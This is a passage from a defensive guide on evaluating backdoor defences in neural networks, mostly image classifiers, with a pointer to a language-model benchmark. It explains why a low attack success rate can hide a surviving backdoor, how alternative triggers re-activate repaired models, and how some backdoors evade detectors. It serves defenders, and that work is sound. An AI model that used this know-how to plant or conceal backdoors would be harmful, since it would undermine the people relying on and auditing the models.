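A defender who tunes a defence on the test attack will overestimate how well the defence works. BackdoorBench, for example, chooses the pruning threshold for a repair method called ANP using the ASR on the test set, which a real defender could not do. When Xu, Xu and Zhu chose the threshold without using the ASR, the accuracy lost to ANP on nearly clean networks rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. A fair test uses one group of triggers to choose the settings and a different group for the final measurement.

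### Why a low ASR does not prove removal

The ASR measures the network's response to one trigger, and a defence can suppress that response without removing the backdoor. Wu and colleagues found that a patch in one corner could sometimes activate a backdoor trained with a patch in another. An attacker can also strengthen the trigger at test time, as Chen and colleagues did. The defender should therefore move, enlarge and strengthen the planted trigger before concluding that the defence worked.

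Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for traces of the backdoor inside repaired networks. They identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared the activity of those neurons in the repaired and original backdoored networks. On their scale, a clean network scores 0 and the backdoored network scores 1. Repaired networks still had high scores when the attack success rate (ASR) was almost zero, and small changes to the original trigger could reactivate the backdoor.

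Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for alternative triggers that look different from the original. They planted four kinds of backdoor in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, by poisoning 5 or 10 per cent of the data with false labels. For each network, they averaged the internal features of clean pictures and of triggered ones, and took the direction from the first average to the second:

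d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean)/‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

They then searched for a small change to each test picture that would maximise

−L(f(x′), target label) + β · φ(x′) · d

Here x′ is the altered picture, and f(x′) and φ(x′) are the network's prediction and internal features for it. The first term pushes the prediction towards the target label. The second term, weighted by β, pushes the features in the direction of the original trigger's effect.

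The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after two repairs. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and neural attention distillation trains it to imitate a clean teacher network.

| Original trigger | ASR after BAN, original trigger | ASR after BAN, alternative triggers | ASR after distillation, original trigger | ASR after distillation, alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
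| White patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware, different for each picture | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Most of the original triggers succeeded at about chance level, while the alternatives succeeded 63 to 88 per cent of the time. The paper's introduction gives more than 90 per cent, but none of these results is that high. Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers with correct labels did not solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, a new search that could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels then succeeded 95 to 99 per cent of the time for the first three backdoors, but only 10 per cent of the time for Input-Aware.

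The study does not establish that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. They are adversarial examples, computed separately for each picture, and these can often push a clean network towards a chosen class too. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested clean networks only with the original triggers and did not search for alternatives on those networks. They also define the "backdoor region" as every set of features that the network classifies as the target label, which would include the features of a real truck.

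A defender can add the missing control by running an ordinary targeted search, with the same limits, on two defended models, one trained with the poison and one without. If the search succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the poisoned model and 75 per cent on the clean one, the backdoor adds little. A large gap would be much better evidence that the backdoor survived. The comparison is especially useful after adversarial training, which makes this kind of search harder whether or not there is a backdoor. Neither study tested adversarial training or augmentation on poisoned data.

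### Rankings depend on the poison rate and dataset

The table gives average ASRs on CIFAR-100 for five of the defences that Abad, Krček and colleagues tested, each with its default settings. Metasift works on the data before training, spectral signatures and Trap and Replace work during training, and the others repair a trained network.

| Defence | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 1% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned | ASR, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, no attack |
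|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 55.3% |
| Neural attention distillation | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |

Metasift had the lowest ASR of the five at 0.5 per cent poisoning and the second highest at 5 per cent. Its low ASR means little here because the network classified only about one clean picture in eight correctly. But on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, Metasift was the only defence that worked well. Its ASR was at most about 1 per cent and its accuracy was roughly 66 to 80 per cent, while distillation and I-BAU severely reduced accuracy.

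Some of the change across the columns may come from differences in which attacks are averaged. One of the five, a clean-label attack called Narcissus, can poison at most 1 per cent of CIFAR-100 because each class is only that large. The averages at 5 and 20 per cent therefore appear to leave out one of the hardest attacks, which could explain why some of the ASRs fall.

Wu and colleagues found clearer cases in which more poison made a single attack easier to stop. A defence called anti-backdoor learning sets aside training pictures that the network learns suspiciously fast. When Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack poisoned 5 per cent of the data, none of the 500 pictures the defence set aside were poisoned, but at 10 per cent all 500 were. Results also varied by dataset, as ANP did well on three datasets of small pictures but much worse on Tiny ImageNet.

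A defender should therefore test the defence at several poison counts, including low ones, on data similar to their own. Neither benchmark tests CutMix or ordinary adversarial training, so their rankings cannot show whether these baselines are better than the alternatives. For language models, *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a common set of attacks and seven defences.

### Signs of failure and what to do next

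If the ASR stays high for an ordinary patch or phrase, the defender should try filtering the training data and then retrain from scratch. Filters that use a network's activations should run on a normally trained network, because adversarial training may undermine them. In the rehearsal, the defender can also count how many of the planted examples a filter finds, which is a better measure of the filter than how many pictures it removes.

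If the ASR rises with the number of poisoned examples and adding clean data does not lower it, the priority is to keep poisoned examples out of the training set. This requires provenance checks, which involve recording where each example came from, limiting how much any one source can supply, and retraining without sources that the defender cannot verify. The same applies if the defence works at 50 poisoned examples but fails at 500.

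If the ASR is low but accuracy on triggered inputs is poor, the defender can try to detect suspicious inputs when the model is in use, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person.

If the ASR varies widely between seeds, or altered triggers still work, the defender should scan the particular model they intend to use. But a scan can miss a backdoor. In a test of three detectors by Abad, Krček and colleagues, successful Narcissus backdoors evaded detection. If doubt remains, a defender with some trusted data can repair the model and repeat the tests. Without trusted data, it is safer to retrain on data from better-controlled sources.
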